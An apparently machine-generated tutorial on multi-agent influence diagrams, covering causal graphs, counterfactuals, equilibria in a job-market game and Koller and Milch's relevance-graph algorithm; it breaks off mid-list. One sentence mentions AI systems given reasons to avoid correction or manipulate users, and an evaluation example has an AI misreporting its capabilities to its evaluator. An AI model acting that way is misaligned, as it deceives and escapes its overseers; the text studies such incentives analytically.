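# Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams and Mechanised Causal Games: Analysing What Agents Have Reason to Do

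## Background: causal graphs, games and influence diagrams

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph that represents a game in the economist's sense, where several agents make decisions and each agent's payoff depends on what the others do. Its nodes represent chance events, decisions and payoffs. The arrows show which variables influence which, and what an agent knows when it decides. A mechanised MAID adds nodes for the agents' decision rules and for the parameters of the game, so it also shows how agents would change their behaviour if the game or another agent changed. Both kinds of diagram draw on older work in probability, causation and game theory.

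### Bayesian networks

A directed graph consists of nodes with arrows between them, and it is acyclic if no route along the arrows leads from a node back to itself. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y. The descendants of X are all the nodes that can be reached from X by following the arrows. In an example from Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, the results of two coin spins determine the prize in a contest, and arrows run from Spin 1 and Spin 2 to Prize.

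A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph of random variables in which each variable has a conditional probability table. The table lists the probabilities of the variable's values for every combination of values of its parents. In the contest the table for Spin 1 has a single row, and the table for Prize has four, one for each pair of results. To get the probability of a complete set of values, multiply one entry from each table:

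$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i} P(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the parents of variable $i$. If the coins are fair and the contestant wins when they match, the probability of two heads and a win is ½ × ½ × 1 = ¼.

Most of the information in such a graph is in its missing arrows. A missing arrow between two variables means that one gives no further information about the other once we know certain other variables. D-separation is the rule for finding all the independences of this kind that a graph implies. To apply it, we look at each path between two variables, regardless of which way its arrows point, and check which variables along it we already know.

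In a chain, X → Y → Z, knowing Y blocks the path between X and Z. If yesterday's share price affects tomorrow's only through today's, then someone who knows today's price learns nothing more about tomorrow's from yesterday's. Knowing Y also blocks the path in a fork, X ← Y → Z. For example, repeated spins of a lopsided coin are evidence about each other only if we don't know how lopsided it is. In a collider, X → Y ← Z, the path is blocked until we learn Y or one of its descendants. In Shachter's example, a guest starts to sneeze at a friend's house. A cold and a cat allergy are unrelated, but once she has sneezed, scratches on the furniture (evidence of a cat) make a cold less likely.

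A set of known variables d-separates X from Z if it blocks every path between them, and X and Z are then independent, given that set, in every distribution that fits the graph. If some path stays open, X and Z are dependent in at least one distribution that fits the graph, but not necessarily in the one at hand (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023, *Reasoning about Causality in Games*). In the coin contest, for example, an arrow joins the first spin and the prize, but with fair coins and a prize for matching, knowing only the first spin doesn't help predict the prize. Graphical tests that rest on d-separation can therefore prove that a variable doesn't matter, but otherwise they show only that it might.

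### Interventions and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Association concerns what we can expect to see, given what we have seen. Intervention concerns what will happen if someone changes a variable from outside the system. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened had something been different, given what actually happened. Answering questions at a higher level requires stronger assumptions.

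Shachter's fuel gauge example illustrates the difference between association and intervention. A mission needs a full tank, and a gauge indicates whether the tank is full. One network has arrows from Tank to Gauge and from Tank to Mission, while another has the chain Gauge → Tank → Mission. Both imply the same independencies, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. If a mechanic forced the needle to "full", however, the tank would become more likely to be full under the second network but not under the first.

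Pearl's do-operator marks the difference in notation. The expression $do(X=x)$ means that someone sets X to x from outside, whereas ordinary conditioning means that we find X at x. In a causal Bayesian network, whose arrows stand for causation, the effect of $do(X=x)$ is easy to compute: delete the arrows into X, fix its value, and leave every other table as it was. X's own factor drops out of the product formula, so for any set of values in which X equals x,

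$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n \mid do(X=x))=\prod_{V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

Observing that the gauge reads "full" raises the probability that the tank is full, but forcing the needle to "full" does not change that probability. A soft intervention gives X a new conditional probability table instead of a fixed value, as when a mechanic swaps the gauge for a less accurate one.

Probability tables aren't enough for counterfactuals, because evidence about the actual case has to carry over to the imagined one. A structural causal model makes this possible by putting all the randomness into outside noise variables, so that every ordinary variable is a deterministic function of its parents and its noise. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a 1994 conference paper that went online later, Heckerman and Shachter (2013) build such a model for smoking and lung cancer. If both are yes-or-no variables,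 cancer can depend on smoking in only four ways, and the noise variable for cancer has one value for each. The probabilities below are invented for the example.

| Type of person | Cancer if she does not smoke | Cancer if she smokes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes it | no | yes | 0.17 |
| Smoking prevents it | yes | no | 0.02 |
| Never | no | no | 0.78 |
| Always | yes | yes | 0.03 |

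Suppose a person's type is independent of whether she smokes. Then 20 per cent of smokers get lung cancer (0.17 + 0.03) and 5 per cent of non-smokers do (0.02 + 0.03). If a woman smoked and got lung cancer, what is the probability that she would have got it had she not smoked?

1. Abduction: update the noise on the evidence. Only "smoking causes it" and "always" fit a smoker with cancer, and their probabilities become 0.17/0.20 = 0.85 and 0.03/0.20 = 0.15.
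2. Action: set smoking to "no", as with the do-operator.
3. Prediction: work out cancer under the updated noise. A non-smoker of these two types gets cancer only if she is of the "always" type, so the answer is 0.15.

That is three times the 5 per cent we would predict for a random person we stopped from smoking, because her illness is evidence about her type and abduction keeps that evidence.

The counterfactual answer of 0.15 depends on probabilities that an experiment cannot establish. A perfect trial would establish the 20 per cent and the 5 per cent, which are sums of rows in the table, but not the rows themselves. If the last column were 0.15, 0, 0.80 and 0.05, the trial results would be the same, but the counterfactual answer would rise to 0.25. If it were 0.20, 0.05, 0.75 and 0, the results would again be the same, but the answer would fall to zero. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality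 from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, makes the general point that many functional models correspond to a single set of conditional distributions, and data cannot show which one is right. A man deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache only has to compare how long the headache would last, in probability, with and without the tablets. Dawid concedes that some counterfactual logic seems unavoidable when the question is what caused an outcome that has already occurred, as in a lawsuit over blame. Counterfactuals can therefore still be useful, but anyone who quotes one should be ready to say where the noise probabilities came from.

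### Games

Unlike the models so far, game theory includes agents with preferences, which it represents by assigning each outcome a number, called the agent's utility or payoff. An agent's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A strategy assigns probabilities to the available actions in every situation where the agent may have to act. It is a best response if no other strategy would give the agent a higher expected utility against the other agents' strategies. The agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others.

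Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, illustrate this with a threat. A deterrer has announced that it will retaliate if an adversary attacks. The adversary chooses whether to attack without knowing whether the deterrer is bluffing. The first number in each cell is the deterrer's payoff.

| | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds off |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrer means it | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
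| Deterrer bluffs | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the adversary is sure to attack, the deterrer does better to bluff, and if the deterrer bluffs, the adversary does better to attack, so bluffing and attacking form an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, making a serious threat and holding off form another. In a third equilibrium, the deterrer makes a serious threat with probability 1/1000 and the adversary attacks with probability 1/1000. Against such an adversary, a serious threat earns 0.001 × (−1000) + 0.999 × 1 = −0.001 and a bluff earns 0.001 × (−1) = −0.001, so the deterrer has no reason to prefer either. The adversary is likewise indifferent between attacking and holding off. The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't select one of the three, which makes it harder to predict how agents will react to a change in the game.

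The game tree, or extensive-form game, is the traditional way to represent moves made in sequence. At each node either chance or an agent moves, each branch is an action, and each leaf gives the payoffs. An information set groups nodes that the agent to move cannot tell apart, so the agent's strategy must be the same at all of them. One can redraw the deterrence game as a tree in which the deterrer moves first and the adversary's two nodes share one information set.

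Hammond and colleagues use a job-market game as their standard example. A worker is hard-working or lazy by chance, knows which, and chooses whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job, based only on education. The game tree has eight leaves, and the firm's one decision appears at four nodes, in two information sets (one for graduates, one for everybody else). In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) argue that such a tree obscures the game's structure. The firm cares about the worker's temperament and not about the degree itself, but a reader can only discover this by comparing payoffs leaf by leaf.

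### Influence diagrams with one agent

An influence diagram adds decision nodes and utility nodes to a Bayesian network. A decision node, usually drawn as a rectangle, has no probability table until the agent supplies one. A utility node, often drawn as a diamond, is a function of its parents, and the agent aims to maximise its expected value. Arrows into chance and utility nodes mean the same as in a Bayesian network, but an arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent will know the variable's value when it chooses.

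In Shachter's example, a traveller has to put down a deposit on a vacation activity after she hears a long-range forecast but before she sees the weather. The arrows are Weather → Forecast, Forecast → Activity, Weather → Satisfaction and Activity → Satisfaction. To add numbers, suppose good and bad weather are equally likely and the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time. The beach has a utility of 10 in good weather and 0 in bad, and a museum has a utility of 6 in either. The beach then has an expected utility of 8 after a good forecast and 2 after a bad one. Her best decision rule is therefore to choose the beach after a good forecast and the museum after a bad one, which gives an expected utility of ½ × 8 + ½ × 6 = 7. Without the arrow from Forecast to Activity, she can do no better than choosing the museum every time, which gives 6.

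A decision rule has the form of a conditional probability table. Once the traveller chooses a rule, her decision behaves like any other random variable and the diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network, so the product formula and d-separation apply. For successive decisions, analysts usually assume "no forgetting", which means that at each decision the agent still knows its earlier choices and everything it knew when it made them.

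A single-agent influence diagram can represent other people's decisions only as chance nodes. Shachter considers a health-care provider deciding whether to offer a screening test. The patient chooses the treatment that follows, so Treatment is a chance node in the provider's diagram, and the provider has to estimate its probabilities. This works if the way the patient chooses does not change with the provider's policy. If it does change, the provider has to reason about the patient's reasoning, and the probabilities come from solving a game.

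### How the idea developed

The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), a later journal printing, presents them as a formal description that a computer can process and a layperson can still read. The diagrams at first had only a mild influence among researchers on automated reasoning. Pearl (2005), in a retrospective note with the same main title, attributes this to a lack of foundations such as an explicit encoding of independencies and efficient inference procedures.

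Arrows in the original influence diagrams did not have to represent causation. Heckerman and Shachter illustrate this with a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whichever side you back, so a diagram with just Bet and Win needs no arrow between them, even though the bet affects whether you win. To address this, they define cause by what decisions can change. Roughly, a set of variables causes X if our decisions can alter X, but cannot do so while that set keeps the same values. A causal influence diagram is then one in which decisions can affect a variable only through its parents. They accept that this definition makes causes relative to the available options. For example, on their account a person's genotype becomes a cause of lung cancer once a therapy that alters genes is among the decisions.

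Dawid, working in statistics, gave influence diagrams a causal reading in 2002. His diagrams, as described in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), add a decision node for each variable that somebody might manipulate, with an arrow into that variable alone. This node determines whether the variable takes its natural course or an experimenter controls it. The mechanism variables added in a mechanised MAID have much the same structure.

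Koller and Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents, for computational reasons, in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001; journal version 2003). In their example, *n* landowners along a new road each decide what to build after seeing only the neighbouring plots to the north. A game tree for this grows exponentially with *n*, whereas their diagram grows linearly. In 2021 Hammond and colleagues added finer notions of equilibrium and open-source software. Their 2023 paper gave the arrows a causal meaning and introduced the mechanised version, citing Heckerman and Shachter's proposal as a precursor.

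An AI system's objective can give it reasons to do things its designers never wanted, such as avoiding correction or manipulating a user. AI researchers adopted influence diagrams because they can reveal those reasons before anyone runs the system. They needed multi-agent influence diagrams because AI systems increasingly interact with people and with one another, so the best choice for each depends on what the others choose.

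## What a multi-agent influence diagram contains and how payoffs follow from it

In the job-market game, a firm sees a worker's education but not the worker's temperament. The game is small enough to solve by hand, yet it contains every kind of variable that a MAID can have. We assume that the worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy.

A job offer adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Going to university lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, whether or not the firm offers a job. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard-working worker and −2 for hiring a lazy one. It gets −1 for rejecting a hard-working worker, because it has missed an opportunity, and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

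### Variables and their tables

Formally, Hammond and colleagues write a MAID as a graph together with its parameters:

$$\mathcal M=(\mathcal G,\theta),\qquad \mathcal G=(N,\mathbf V,\mathscr E),\qquad \mathbf V=\mathbf X\cup\mathbf D\cup\mathbf U$$

Here $N$ is the set of agents, $\mathbf V$ the set of variables and $\mathscr E$ the set of arrows, which must not form a cycle. Every variable is a chance variable (in $\mathbf X$), a decision (in $\mathbf D$) or a utility variable (in $\mathbf U$), and each decision and utility variable belongs to one agent. The parameters $\theta$ are the conditional probability tables for every variable except the decisions, whose tables the agents choose.

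| Variable | Kind | Parents | Where its table comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$: hard-working or lazy | chance | none | ½ for each value |
| $D^1$: university or not | worker's decision | $T$ | the worker's choice |
| $D^2$: offer or rejection | firm's decision | $D^1$ | the firm's choice |
| $U^1$ | worker's utility | $T$, $D^1$, $D^2$ | the worker's payoffs |
| $U^2$ | firm's utility | $T$, $D^2$ | the firm's payoffs |

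In Koller and Milch's definition, a utility variable has no arrows out of it, so a payoff cannot influence anything else in the game. An agent may have several utility variables, and its total payoff is their sum. For example, we could split the worker's utility into a salary, which depends only on $D^2$, and a cost of study, which depends on $T$ and $D^1$.

In their 2021 paper, Hammond and colleagues call the graph alone a multi-agent influence diagram, and the graph with its numbers a multi-agent influence *model*. Their 2023 paper uses "MAID" for the graph and numbers together. The distinction still matters because anything we can prove from the graph alone holds for every choice of numbers.

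### What the arrows mean

As in a single-agent influence diagram, arrows into chance and utility variables represent dependence, and arrows into decisions represent observation. Many authors draw the observation arrows dotted or dashed. The diagram has an arrow from $T$ to $U^1$ because going to university lowers a lazy worker's utility more than a hard-working one's. The game's parameters fix how a chance variable depends on its parents, whereas an agent may respond to an observation or ignore it. The firm, for instance, can hire everybody, with or without a degree.

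A missing arrow into a decision limits the rules an agent can follow. There is no arrow from $T$ to $D^2$, so the firm cannot see the worker's temperament and has to treat hard-working and lazy graduates alike. A missing arrow into a utility variable limits what the agent directly cares about. There is no arrow from $D^1$ to $U^2$, so the degree itself is worth nothing to the firm.

The firm's decision can still depend on the worker's temperament, through the chain $T \to D^1 \to D^2$. If only hard workers go to university and the firm hires only graduates, then only hard workers get job offers. The arrow from $D^1$ to $D^2$ means that the firm sees what the worker did, but not the rule the worker followed, and what the firm can infer about temperament from a degree depends on that rule.

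Adding or removing one observation can change what an agent can achieve. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes a person who evaluates an AI system. The system's capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9, and the system reports either high or low. The evaluator sees both the true level and the report, then decides whether to deploy the system. She gets 1 for deploying a system that reported honestly, −5 for deploying one that did not, and 0 for not deploying.

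Suppose the system always reports "low". The evaluator can deploy it only when the report is true, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If we delete the arrow from the true level to her decision, she has to treat all "low" reports alike. Deploying now gives her an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. Refusing gives 0, so deploying is her best response to this system.

When an agent makes several decisions, each decision needs its own arrows. In an example from Koller and Milch, Alice is considering building a patio, but her neighbour Bob's tree blocks the ocean view. She first decides whether to poison the tree. Bob then decides whether to pay for a tree doctor. He can see whether the tree is getting sick, but not whether Alice poisoned it. Finally, Alice decides whether to build, knowing whether the doctor came but not how healthy the tree is.

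Bob's decision therefore has an arrow from the tree's sickness and none from the poisoning. Alice's building decision has an arrow from the doctor's visit and none from the tree's health. It also needs an arrow from the poisoning for Alice to remember whether she poisoned the tree, because an agent in a MAID knows only the values of the variables with arrows into its current decision.

### Decision rules, policies and profiles

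A decision rule for a decision $D$ gives the probability of each action for every combination of values of $D$'s parents. We write it $\pi_D(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)$, where $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ stands for those parents. Hammond and colleagues call each combination of values a decision context. The worker has two contexts, hard-working and lazy, and the firm also has two, degree and no degree. As each decision has only two actions, four numbers describe everything the agents can do:

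- $a$ is the probability that a hard worker goes to university.
- $b$ is the probability that a lazy worker goes to university.
- $r$ is the probability that the firm makes an offer to a graduate.
- $s$ is the probability that the firm makes an offer to a non-graduate.

A rule is pure if all its probabilities are 0 or 1. An agent's policy consists of one rule for each of its decisions, so Alice's policy contains two rules, and the worker's and the firm's contain one each. A policy profile contains a policy for every agent. Koller and Milch use "strategy" and "strategy profile" instead of "policy" and "policy profile", as does some recent work, including *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

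A policy profile supplies the tables that the MAID lacked and so turns it into a Bayesian network, just as the traveller's rule did for her diagram. In the vocabulary of *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014), each decision becomes a chance variable that "implements" the agent's strategy. The probability of a complete set of values $\mathbf v$ under the profile $\pi$ is again a product of table entries:

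$$P^{\pi}(\mathbf v)=\prod_{V\in \mathbf X\cup\mathbf U}P(v\mid \mathrm{pa}_V)\;\prod_{D\in\mathbf D}\pi_D(d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$$

The game fixes the factors in the left-hand product, and the agents choose those in the right-hand one. In the job-market game the utilities follow with certainty from the other variables and contribute a factor of 1, which leaves

$$P^{\pi}(t,d^1,d^2)=P(t)\;\pi_{D^1}(d^1\mid t)\;\pi_{D^2}(d^2\mid d^1)$$

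Suppose hard workers go to university half the time and lazy workers never do, while the firm hires every graduate and four in five non-graduates ($a=½$, $b=0$, $r=1$, $s=4/5$). Then only five combinations have positive probability.

| Temperament | University | Firm's response | Probability | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard-working | yes | offer | ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25 | 4 | 3 |
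| hard-working | no | offer | ½ × ½ × 4/5 = 0.20 | 5 | 3 |
| hard-working | no | rejection | ½ × ½ × 1/5 = 0.05 | 0 | −1 |
| lazy | no | offer | ½ × 1 × 4/5 = 0.40 | 5 | −2 |
| lazy | no | rejection | ½ × 1 × 1/5 = 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

### From probabilities to expected payoffs

An agent's expected utility is the expected sum of its utility variables. We could compute it by going through every row of a table like the one above, multiplying payoff by probability and adding up the results. There is a shorter way. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so we can treat each utility variable separately. A utility variable depends only on its parents, so we can also group together all the rows in which the parents have the same values. This gives Koller and Milch's formula for agent $i$, whose utility variables form the set $\mathbf U^i$:

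$$EU^i(\pi)=\sum_{U\in\mathbf U^i}\;\sum_{\mathrm{pa}_U}U(\mathrm{pa}_U)\,P^{\pi}(\mathrm{pa}_U)$$

To calculate the firm's expected utility, we need only the joint probabilities of temperament and hiring. Under the profile in the table, the firm hires a hard worker with probability 0.45, hires a lazy worker with probability 0.40 and rejects a hard worker with probability 0.05. Its expected utility is 3 × 0.45 − 2 × 0.40 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

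The worker's expected utility is the expected salary minus the expected cost of study. An offer comes with probability 0.85, and a hard worker goes to university with probability 0.25, so the expected utility is 5 × 0.85 − 1 × 0.25 = 4.

The same substitution works for some of the decisions at a time. If we put in the rules of every agent but one, what remains is a single-agent influence diagram, and solving it gives that agent's best response. With $\pi^{-i}$ for the policies of all agents except $i$, the condition for a Nash equilibrium is

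$$EU^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\;\ge\;EU^i(\hat\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \hat\pi^i \text{ open to it}$$

Some MAIDs have no equilibrium when agents randomise separately at each decision, and whether one exists can depend on what the agents remember. The job-market game has infinitely many equilibria.

None of these payoffs would change if we drew the game as a tree. In Koller and Milch's procedure for the conversion, we order the variables so that parents come before their children, then split the tree on every decision and on every chance variable that some agent observes. Two nodes for the same decision go into one information set if the decision's parents have the same values at both. We use probabilistic inference to compute the probabilities at nature's moves and to average the payoffs at the leaves over any unobserved variables.

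Decision contexts then correspond one to one with information sets, so each policy profile has a counterpart in the tree with the same payoffs for every agent, and the equilibria are the same. Koller and Milch concede that a MAID with plain tables can be exponentially larger than the tree when the available moves depend heavily on what happened earlier. Hammond and colleagues answer in their 2021 paper that a MAID need never take up more space than the game tree if each variable's probabilities are stored as a small tree instead of a table.

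### Finding the equilibria of the job-market game

An agent has to know what game it is in to find its best response. Foxabbott and colleagues point out that the MAID is usually assumed to be common knowledge, meaning that all the agents know it, know that the others know it, and so on. The worker and the firm therefore both know the prior of ½ and each other's payoffs.

We start with pure rules, of which each agent has four. The first number in each cell is the worker's expected utility, averaged over the two temperaments, and the second is the firm's.

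| | Hire everybody | Hire graduates only | Hire non-graduates only | Hire nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attend | 5, 0.5 | 0, −0.5 | 5, 0.5 | 0, −0.5 |
| Attend if hard-working | 4.5, 0.5 | 2, 1.5 | 2, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Attend if lazy | 4, 0.5 | 1.5, −1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | −1, −0.5 |
| Always attend | 3.5, 0.5 | 3.5, 0.5 | −1.5, −0.5 | −1.5, −0.5 |

It is not an equilibrium for hard workers to go to university, lazy workers to stay away and the firm to hire only graduates, although the firm would earn 1.5 from this. A lazy worker would get nothing by staying away and 5 − 2 = 3 by attending, because the 5 gained from the job outweighs the 2 lost by going to university. The worker would therefore switch to always attending, which would raise the worker's average payoff from 2 to 3.5.

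The table has only three cells in which neither agent can gain by switching: "never attend" with "hire everybody", "never attend" with "hire non-graduates only", and "always attend" with "hire graduates only". To find the equilibria in which an agent randomises, we need to know when each agent is willing to do so.

Let $\mu$ be the probability that an applicant is hard-working, given the education the firm sees. An offer gives the firm $3\mu-2(1-\mu)=5\mu-2$ and a rejection gives it $-\mu$. The firm therefore makes an offer if $\mu$ is above 1/3, rejects if it is below, and may randomise only if it is exactly 1/3. Bayes' rule gives $\mu$ for each observation that can occur:

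$$\mu_{\text{degree}}=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad \mu_{\text{no degree}}=\frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

A degree changes the worker's probability of an offer from $s$ to $r$, so it is worth $5(r-s)$ to the worker. A hard worker attends if this exceeds 1, that is, if the gap $r-s$ is above 1/5. A lazy worker attends if the gap is above 2/5.

- If the gap is below 1/5, nobody attends. A non-graduate is then hard-working with probability ½, which is above 1/3, so the firm hires all non-graduates and $s=1$. The gap cannot be positive when $s=1$, so any value of $r$ is consistent with nobody attending.
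- If the gap is exactly 1/5, lazy workers stay away and hard workers are indifferent. Some hard workers must attend, since otherwise $s$ would again be 1 and $r$ would have to be 6/5. Every graduate is then hard-working, so $r=1$ and $s=4/5$. The firm randomises over non-graduates only if $(1-a)/(2-a)=1/3$, which gives $a=½$.
- If the gap is between 1/5 and 2/5, exactly the hard workers attend. Education then reveals temperament, so the firm sets $r=1$ and $s=0$. That makes the gap 1, which is a contradiction.
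- If the gap is 2/5 or more, all hard workers attend. A graduate is then hard-working with probability at least ½, so $r=1$ and $s$ is at most 3/5. If any lazy workers stayed away, every non-graduate would be lazy and the firm would set $s=0$. The gap would then be 1, and those lazy workers would do better to attend. So everybody attends.

The result is the three families of equilibria that Hammond and colleagues list, and the case analysis shows that there are no others.

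| | Firm's response to a degree | Firm's response to no degree | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attends | offer with any probability $q$ from 0 to 1 | offer | 5 | 1/2 |
| Half of hard workers attend, no lazy ones | offer | offer with probability 4/5 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Everybody attends | offer | offer with any probability $q$ from 0 to 3/5 | 7/2 | 1/2 |

When nobody attends, neither player can gain by deviating. The worker already gets 5, the highest payoff in the game. The firm earns ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = ½ by hiring non-graduates and would earn −½ by rejecting them.

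When half of the hard workers attend, a hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 5 × 4/5 = 4 without one. A lazy worker gets 4 by not attending and 3 by attending. The firm prefers to hire graduates, all of whom are hard-working. Non-graduates are hard-working with probability 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so the firm gets −1/3 whether it makes them an offer or rejects them. The product formula example above uses this profile.

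When everybody attends, a hard worker gets 4 and a lazy one gets 3, for an average of 7/2. Staying away would give either one $5q$, which is at most 3 because $q$ is at most 3/5. A lazy worker is therefore indifferent when $q$ is exactly 3/5 and does worse by staying away when $q$ is lower. The firm again earns ½ by hiring and would earn −½ by rejecting everybody.

Hiring everybody is always among the firm's best responses, even when it randomises, so its payoff is the same in all three families and never better than it could get by ignoring education. The worker would be best off if nobody went to university. With these numbers, education in equilibrium only takes the worker's money and time, but neither type of worker can gain by skipping it if the firm is unlikely to hire non-graduates.

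### The firm's free choices

The probability $q$ appears in the table wherever the firm has a rule for an observation that never occurs. The firm never sees a graduate if nobody attends, or a non-graduate if everybody does. Its expected utility weights each decision context by its probability, so a context with probability zero contributes nothing, and every response to it is equally good for the firm. Koller and Milch's condition for an optimal decision rule therefore applies only to contexts with positive probability.

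The worker's incentives explain why $q$ can be as high as 1 in one family but only 3/5 in the other. If the firm hired non-graduates with a probability above 3/5, lazy workers would get more than 3 by skipping university, so it would no longer be an equilibrium for everybody to attend. When nobody attends, no response to graduates could tempt the worker to go, because university has a cost and the worker is already certain of a job.

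Some of these free choices are more plausible than others. If the firm met an applicant of the kind it never expected, it would have reason to reject the applicant only if it thought the chance of a hard worker was at most 1/3. University lowers a lazy worker's payoff more than a hard worker's, so this belief is reasonable about a lone non-graduate when everybody else attends, but odder about a lone graduate when nobody else does. Nash equilibrium does not require the firm to have any such belief, so it allows the whole range of $q$ in both families.

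As long as the agents keep to their policies, $q$ has no effect on anyone's payoff. It can affect payoffs if somebody makes the worker attend without the firm knowing, because the firm may then meet a graduate in an equilibrium where the worker never chooses to attend.

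## Which decisions depend on which, and solving a game in pieces

We had to solve the job-market game all at once because the firm and the worker each have a best rule that depends on the other's rule. Many games are easier. If an agent can find its best rule for one decision without knowing the rules for the others, we can solve that decision first, then treat it as a chance variable when we solve the decisions that depend on it. Koller and Milch showed how to find such decisions from the graph alone, without using the payoffs.

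### Strategic relevance

In the patio example, Alice needs to know Bob's decision rule to decide whether to poison his tree, because her choice depends on how likely he is to call the tree doctor. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's decision rule, because he can see whether the tree is getting sick and, given what he sees, its chance of surviving the winter doesn't depend on whether she poisoned it.

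A decision $D'$ is strategically relevant to a decision $D$ if there are two policy profiles that differ only in the rule for $D'$, and some rule for $D$ is optimal against one of them but not against the other. Nobody could check this definition by going through all pairs of profiles. Koller and Milch replace it with a graphical test, which they call s-reachability:

1. List the payoff variables of the agent who makes decision $D$, and keep only those that are descendants of $D$. The agent cannot affect its other payoffs at this point.
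2. Give $D'$ an extra parent, which stands for the decision rule at $D'$.
3. Treat $D$ and all its parents as known, and check whether d-separation leaves any path open from the extra parent to a payoff variable on the list.

If a path is open, $D'$ is s-reachable from $D$. With $\Pi_{D'}$ for the extra parent, $\mathbf U^i$ for the agent's payoff variables and $\mathrm{Desc}_D$ for the descendants of $D$, the condition is

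$$\Pi_{D'}\not\perp \mathbf U^i\cap \mathrm{Desc}_D \;\mid\; D,\mathrm{Pa}_D$$

where $\perp$ stands for d-separation.

In the job-market game, the firm's rule is relevant to the worker, who has to know how the firm hires in order to choose $D^1$. The worker's payoff $U^1$ is a descendant of $D^1$, and the known variables are $D^1$ and the temperament $T$. The path $\Pi_{D^2}\to D^2\to U^1$ is open because it is a chain through $D^2$, which the worker doesn't know.

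For the firm, the payoff variable is $U^2$ and the known variables are $D^2$ and $D^1$. The path $\Pi_{D^1}\to D^1\leftarrow T\to U^2$ has a collider at $D^1$, and knowing $D^1$ opens the path. The firm therefore has to know the worker's rule even though it sees what the worker did, because the rule determines what the firm can infer about temperament from a degree. If the firm could also see temperament, knowing $T$ would block the path, and we could solve the firm's decision by itself.

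The two tests give different results in a second game, from Hammond and colleagues, in which two robots share a warehouse. Robot one fulfils orders, quickly or slowly, and if it moves quickly it breaks something with probability 1/3. Robot two sees how fast robot one moves, but not whether anything broke, and decides whether to patrol. A patrol repairs any breakage, but half of the time it obstructs robot one, which then earns nothing. Otherwise robot one earns 5 for a quick order or 2 for a slow one, minus 3 if it breaks something. Robot two earns 6 if nothing is left broken, minus 1 if it patrols. The expected payoffs, with robot one's first, are as follows.

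| | Robot two patrols | Robot two does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Robot two's rule is relevant to robot one, through the same kind of chain as in the worker's case, but robot one's rule is irrelevant to robot two. Robot one's speed affects robot two's payoff only through the risk of breakage, robot two already knows the speed, and no hidden variable influences both the speed and robot two's payoff.

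This game also shows why the definition needs the qualification that Hammond and colleagues include. Suppose robot one always moves quickly. "Always patrol" is then optimal for robot two, but it stops being optimal if robot one starts to move slowly, so under the plain definition robot one's rule would be relevant after all. "Always patrol" fails only because it gives the wrong action for an observation that never occurred while robot one moved quickly. "Patrol only if robot one moves quickly" is optimal in both cases, so the refined definition doesn't count this as relevance.

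Like other tests based on d-separation, s-reachability can show that a decision is irrelevant, but otherwise it shows only that the decision might matter. Koller and Milch prove that no purely graphical test could be more precise.

The order of moves is a poor guide to relevance. Two agents who move at the same time usually need to know each other's rules, but an agent can ignore the other's rule if its own payoff doesn't depend on the other's move. The firm needs to know the worker's rule even though it moves second and sees the worker's move.

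### The relevance graph and the algorithm

A relevance graph has a node for each decision and an arrow from $D'$ to $D$ if $D'$ is relevant to $D$. The arrows point the other way in some papers, including Koller and Milch's from 2001. The warehouse game's graph has a single arrow, from robot two's decision to robot one's, while the job-market game's graph has arrows in both directions. The time to construct the graph grows only with the square of the number of variables in the MAID.

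If a relevance graph has no cycles, we can solve the decisions one at a time, each after all the decisions relevant to it. In the patio example, we first solve Bob's decision about the doctor, then Alice's decision whether to build, then her decision whether to poison the tree. This isn't the reverse of the order in which they act, since Alice decides whether to build after Bob has made his decision. We can start with Bob because he doesn't care about the patio. We need his decision rule before we can solve Alice's decision whether to build, because she can't see the tree's health and has to infer it from whether the doctor came.

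Where the relevance graph does have cycles, we have to solve some decisions together. A strongly connected component is a set of decisions in which the arrows lead from each one to every other. If we make these sets as large as possible, the arrows between them can't form a cycle, so we can put the components in order. Koller and Milch's algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with any policy profile that gives every action a positive probability, so that every observation the agents' choices can produce may occur.
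2. Take the first unsolved component in the order. We have already solved all the decisions outside it that are relevant to it.
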